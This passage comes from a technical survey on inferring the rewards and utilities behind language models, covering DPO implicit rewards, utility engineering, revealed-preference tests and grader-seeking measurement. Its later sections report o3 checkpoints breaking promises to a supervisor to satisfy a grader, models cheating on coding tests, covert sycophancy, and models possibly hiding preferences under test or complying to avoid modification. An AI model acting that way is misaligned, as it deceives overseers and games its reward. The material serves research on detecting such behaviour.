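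Because the constants are unknown, the observer can compare the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, but not of answers to different prompts. Adding 100 to the reward for every answer to one prompt would produce the same model, because the model does not choose which prompts it receives.

The formula also assumes that training reached its optimum. Suppose the true reward gap is 0.5 and β is 0.1. Full training would raise the first answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.97. If the developers stop when it reaches 0.6, the observer infers a gap of only 0.18.

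The observer must also know the reference model. Suppose the model was first trained to imitate human answers, and this raised the probability of the first answer from 0.1 to 0.2. An observer who used the model from before that training as the reference would infer a gap of 0.26 instead of 0.18, and would attribute to the reward what the model had learned by imitation. A wrong β matters less, because it rescales all the gaps without changing how the answers to a prompt rank.

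Without a penalty, the training problem is a linear program over the probabilities, and its solution is generally a corner where the best answer has probability one. The observer then learns which answer is best but not how much better it is than the others, as with the two-task agent.

An exact fit from the formula is not evidence that a reward produced the model. For any two language models that give every answer some probability, the formula returns a reward for which one is the optimal result of training the other, even if no such training took place. The reward describes the difference between the two models, but doesn't show whether the trained model pursues that reward in new situations.

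### Rewards implicit in language models

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues used this formula to train models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains their method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO). In the usual approach, developers first fit a separate reward model to people's comparisons of answers. They assume that a person prefers answer w to answer l with probability

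1 / (1 + exp(−(r(w) − r(l)))),

which is the *Bradley-Terry model*. DPO replaces r with β·ln(π/π_ref). The unknown constant cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt, so developers can train the language model on the comparisons directly. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the inversion makes no assumptions about r, so it holds even for the true reward.

In the two-answer example, the trained model implicitly predicts that a person would prefer the first answer 86% of the time if β = 1, but only 54% if β = 0.1.

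Researchers have since used these *implicit rewards* for other purposes. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects training data using the gap between two answers' implicit rewards. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) discusses using them to score the individual steps of an answer. Steps can be scored separately because the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum with one term per token, and so is the implicit reward.

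However, *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* warns that one such method fits the total reward to whether the whole answer is correct, but then uses partial sums to score unfinished answers. Labels for whole answers do not determine how to divide the reward between steps. The same ambiguity arose earlier for an agent whose two steps were worth 1 in total.

### Recovering a known training reward

Several studies have trained a language model on a known reward and then tried to recover that reward from the model's outputs. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier to provide the reward. They then fitted a linear reward on the models' internal representations of text, using a margin-based loss that favours the trained model's outputs over the original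 model's.

The recovered rewards classified test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, compared with 50% for guessing. But the method pairs non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the original, so the observer has already sorted the outputs by toxicity, the quality the method is supposed to discover.

Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models. On one set of prompts, the original training had reduced the smaller model's rate of toxic outputs from 12.4% to 6.7%, and training on the recovered reward reduced it to 6.2%. For the larger model, the original training had reduced the rate only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so the similar rate after training on the recovered reward, 22.3%, is weak evidence of success.

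Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting, and found several that classified text about equally well but assigned different rewards. Some mainly penalized toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. They interpret this variety as reflecting different human preferences. Some of it may not, because adding a constant to a reward can turn a penalty for toxic text into a bonus for non-toxic text without changing what a model should write.

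*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a whole distribution over rewards. It uses a Gaussian prior centred on zero and a Bradley-Terry likelihood that treats the trained model's output as preferred to the original model's. In the toxicity tests, the posterior mean reward was higher for the trained model's output in 75% of pairs for a model with one billion parameters and 77% for one with eight billion. In the helpfulness tests, it was higher in about 73% of pairs for both.

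These figures are hard to interpret without knowing the best possible score. In the two-answer example above, the two models give the same answer 44% of the time, so even the exact reward would identify the trained model's output in only 70% of pairs.

Bou and colleagues also split the data into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the next round's prior. The posterior was much narrower after five rounds than with a single round, but accuracy was almost the same, at 75% with five rounds and 76% with one. They interpret the narrowing as reduced ambiguity. But Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the observer uses the data all at once or in parts. If both versions used the same data, the extra narrowing must come from the approximation. If the single round used less data, the narrowing doesn't show that the model of the agent is right, because more data would narrow the posterior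 even under a wrong model.

Training new models on the inferred rewards gave a more convincing result. A model trained on the reward from the first round learned to produce fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words but make no sense. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, and the text stayed fluent.

The posterior can also help the observer detect unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and measured how well different signals identified the affected outputs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The variance of the inferred reward scored about 0.87, while the toxicity score scored about 0.57. They also report a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and distance from the training data. This is partly to be expected, because the variance of a linear reward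 is a weighted sum of squares and products of the features, so it generally grows as the features move away from their average.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) recover rewards without reading any probabilities. For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and several from the original, and train a network to pick out the trained model's answer. The best possible network scores each answer by ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant, which is the closed-form reward divided by β. In the two-answer example, a network given one of each answer should assign odds of six to one that the first came from the trained model.

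The rewards that Beigi and colleagues recovered had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. When they trained new models on the recovered rewards, a judge preferred these models to the originals about half the time. The researchers acknowledge that many rewards could explain the same model, and aim only for one that explains how training changed its behaviour.

Beigi and colleagues then break the reward down into interpretable features to find out whether the model has learned to exploit flaws in its training reward, such as a bias towards long answers. They flag a feature if its average contribution on known examples of exploitation is at least two standard deviations above normal. This can show which part of the reward is responsible for a known problem, but it requires examples of that problem.

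### Utilities from forced choices

Other researchers give a model pairs of options and infer a utility for each option. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented 23 language models with pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred. The fitted utility of each outcome was a Gaussian with its own mean μ and variance σ², so the probability of choosing x over y is

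Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. For the largest models, less than 1% did. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

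A low cycle rate shows that a model's choices largely fit a consistent ranking of the outcomes, but not that the ranking reflects an objective. For example, a program that always picks the alphabetically first option never produces a cycle.

The most widely discussed results are exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of N lives in a country as a·ln(N) + b, and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two countries have the same a, their exchange rate is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. When a is small, a small difference in utility can therefore produce a very large exchange rate.

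The rates also depend on the wording. When one critic reran the experiment with questions that stated who would die under each option as well as who would be saved, GPT-4o's rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7. The paper's first author replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, but agreed that a model does not have a single utility function. The author also reported that the rates move closer to one when models reason before answering.

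In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise a similar concern about surveys of language models' cultural values. They test whether the results reflect the model or the survey's design, and find significant limitations.

Even when preferences contain no cycles, the sizes of the utilities may not mean anything. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) test sizes directly, using models' judgements of what a person would want. If a person would pay 50 dollars for one item and 30 for another, they should accept 20 dollars to swap the first for the second. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the models' judgements.

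Choosing an outcome in a survey has no consequences for the model, so in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. They strongly preferred questions about the subjects they write about when they can choose the topic. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, and the estimated effect was equivalent to choosing an otherwise similar question instead about 86% of the time.

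Wang and colleagues fit utilities with a squared-norm penalty, which acts as a Gaussian prior centred on indifference. They call the avoidance of unwelcome truths "covert sycophancy". The choices would also fit a model that had learned to avoid sensitive subjects whatever the user wanted to hear. Distinguishing these explanations would require sensitive questions with welcome answers.

A utility that predicts choices very well may not predict other behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. If the utilities motivated the models, the models should have written better when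 they ranked the outcome highly.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The high-ranked outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work, although the models could write better when asked. One explanation is that the models did not believe in the sponsor. But the harmful outcomes lowered the quality of their work, so the models did not entirely ignore the promised consequences. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent preferences in forced choices are not evidence that a model will work towards the outcomes it prefers.

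### Afriat's theorem as an inverse linear program

The studies so far assume a particular form for the objective or for the agent's mistakes. Economists can test whether any reasonable objective could explain a set of choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this test from Paul Samuelson's work in 1938 to a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967.

Suppose that in each situation t, an agent faces prices p_t and spends its whole budget on a bundle of goods x_t. If it maximizes a smooth, concave utility function U, the KKT conditions say that the gradient of U at x_t equals λ_t·p_t for the goods it buys, where λ_t is the shadow price of its budget. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so for any other observed bundle x_s,

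U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t·(p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t),

where U_t is the utility of x_t. The observer knows all the prices and bundles, so these inequalities are linear in the unknown numbers U_t and λ_t. With T choices, there are 2T unknowns and T·(T−1) inequalities, and a linear program can determine whether they have a solution in which every λ_t is positive.

Afriat's theorem says that a well-behaved utility function explains all the choices if there are numbers U_t and positive numbers λ_t such that U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t·(p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t) for every pair of observations s and t, where x_t is the bundle chosen at prices p_t. The observer can construct such a function by taking, at each bundle x, the smallest of the values U_t + λ_t·(p_t·x − p_t·x_t). Testing whether these numbers exist is therefore a form of inverse optimization in which the observer infers a whole function and does not have to choose its features.

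*Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains that the inequalities have a solution exactly when the choices satisfy the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP). If an agent picks x_t when it could have afforded x_s, the choice shows that it likes x_t at least as much as x_s. GARP requires that whenever the agent picks x_s instead, x_t costs at least the agent's whole budget. The same must hold when a chain of such choices leads from x_t to x_s.

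For example, an AI agent has 6 dollars a day to spend on computing time and data. On Monday, computing costs 2 dollars per unit and data costs 1, and it buys 3 units of computing. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it buys 3 units of data. On each day it could have bought the other day's bundle for 3 dollars and had money left over. The inequalities require

U_Tue ≤ U_Mon − 3·λ_Mon and U_Mon ≤ U_Tue − 3·λ_Tue.

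Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3·(λ_Mon + λ_Tue), which is impossible, so no utility function that increases with both goods explains the two choices.

The *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI) measures how serious such a violation is. The observer multiplies every budget by a factor e when working out what else the agent could have afforded, and finds the largest e at which the contradiction disappears. Here it is 0.5, since the other bundle always cost half the budget. The index measures suboptimality as a share of the budget, and a value of 1 normally means the choices pass the test. *Revealed Rationality* notes that the index can be 1 even though the choices violate GARP, if the agent could only just afford an alternative.

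Passing a GARP test may mean very little. If prices never change and the agent always spends its whole budget, no choices can violate GARP. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) describes how to judge a test by the smallest change in the budgets that would have produced a violation. If only a large change would have done so, the test was weak. An agent can also pass a demanding test by following a mechanical rule. For example, an agent that always spends half its money on each of two goods satisfies GARP at all prices, even if it has no use for either.

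*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) applied the test to an OpenAI model, giving it 25 decisions in each of several domains and scoring its choices with the CCEI. According to Mazeika and colleagues, early tests of this kind show that language models can act rationally in small, constrained tasks. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds that results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

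The survey also questions whether the theory fits language models, since the theory assumes a single agent that chooses from explicit budgets. A model that plays a cautious accountant in one prompt and a gambler in the next may violate GARP even if each role's choices are consistent. *Revealed Rationality* suggests fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within the batch.

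### A situation designed to separate two objectives

A trained agent can pass every consistency test and still pursue an objective its developers did not intend. In one example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead. Both objectives produce the same behaviour when the coin is there, so an observer has to move the coin to find out which one the agent learned.

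A similar problem arises with language models, which developers often train with a *grader*, an automated process that scores their outputs. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to do what they want behaves exactly like one that tries to get a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what the model believes about the grader.

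Researchers trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one set of documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership insists on honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished at any cost. Each copy was then given a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. It could complete the task by breaking that promise.

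The table shows what different objectives predict and how often two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise. Both checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

| | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Always be honest | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| Always finish the task | Breaks promise | Breaks promise |
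| Please the leadership | Keeps promise | Breaks promise |
| Please the grader | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
| Early checkpoint | Broke it 40% of the time | Broke it 24% of the time |
| Late checkpoint | Broke it 87% of the time | Broke it 9% of the time |

The late checkpoint fits "please the grader" much better than the other three. We can also estimate weights from these rates. Suppose the checkpoint's choices follow the Boltzmann model, and its reward for breaking the promise is c + g − l in the first condition and c − g + l in the second, where g is the weight on the grader's preference, l is the weight on the leadership's, and c covers everything else. The difference between the log-odds in the two conditions is then 2·(g − l), which gives g − l ≈ 0.4 for the early checkpoint and 2.1 for the late one. We cannot determine g and l separately from this experiment. Højmark and colleagues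 similarly describe their method as measuring the *relative* influence of the authorities they compare.

The two authorities' preferences must conflict. In earlier experiments, the documents described only one authority's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style that the documents described as required by EU law, because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply. An observer could have mistaken this for obedience to EU law.

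To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. They measured which authority each copy sided with on neutral questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three copies. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the copy trained to please users, which appeared to favour the grader slightly. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mainly to weak training of that copy, since its preferences had at least moved towards users. Even so, the failure is a reason to be careful when interpreting small gaps between authorities in an unfamiliar model.

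Højmark and colleagues then applied the style test to four o3 checkpoints. On average over 14 sets of tasks, the influence of the grader's preferences increased during training, whether the opposing authority was users, the leadership or EU law. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little. This suggests that the later checkpoints had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

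The method also detected a difference in two models that another group, the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. One shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

The evidence that training increases this tendency comes from a single training run. The method also requires training the model on new documents, which could change more than its beliefs about the grader. A model that recognizes the test may hide its preferences. The method also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The grader's approval may be the model's final goal, or the model may comply to avoid being modified while it pursues a different goal. Højmark and colleagues point out that both kinds of model respond to the grader in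 the same way while there is oversight. Telling them apart would require a situation where the model believes the grader can no longer affect it.

### Testing the form of the reward

The closed-form inverse fits any pair of models because it allows a separate reward for each answer. An observer who assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features gets a test that can fail. For each pair of answers to the same prompt,

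θ·(the difference in features) = β·(the difference in ln(π/π_ref)).

If the observer can read both models' probabilities, each pair gives a linear equation in the weights θ, rather than the linear inequality that a single choice gives. With d features, d suitable pairs determine the weights, and the observer can use any further pairs to test them. Suppose making an answer polite raises the inferred reward by 2, and adding an example raises it by 1. If doing both raises it by 5, no weighted sum of those two features fits all three changes, so the observer needs other features or has made a wrong assumption about training.

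Developers could also test whether training reached its optimum by training the same reference model on the same reward with two different values of the penalty β. If β = 0.1 raises an answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, β = 0.2 should raise it to only 0.38. If it doesn't, at least one of the runs did not reach the optimum. The test requires a second training run, but developers don't need to know the reward.

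Much of the theory in earlier sections has not yet been tested in this way. No published study appears to compute the full inverse-feasible set for a large language model, or to compare the incenter, the circumcenter and a nominal objective as ways to choose from it. Methods designed for unrepresentative data are also worth trying, because an observer's test prompts may differ greatly from the prompts people actually use.

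These methods are harder to apply to agents that act over many steps. Bou and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each answer as a single decision. If each token is treated as a decision instead, the state is all the text so far. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens, far too many states for the basic linear program for inverse reinforcement learning. When an agent browses the web or runs code, the observer also does not know how each action changes the state. Kamoutsi and colleagues' feature-based approximations are a possible starting point, but nobody yet has a suitable list of features for an agent that can write any program.
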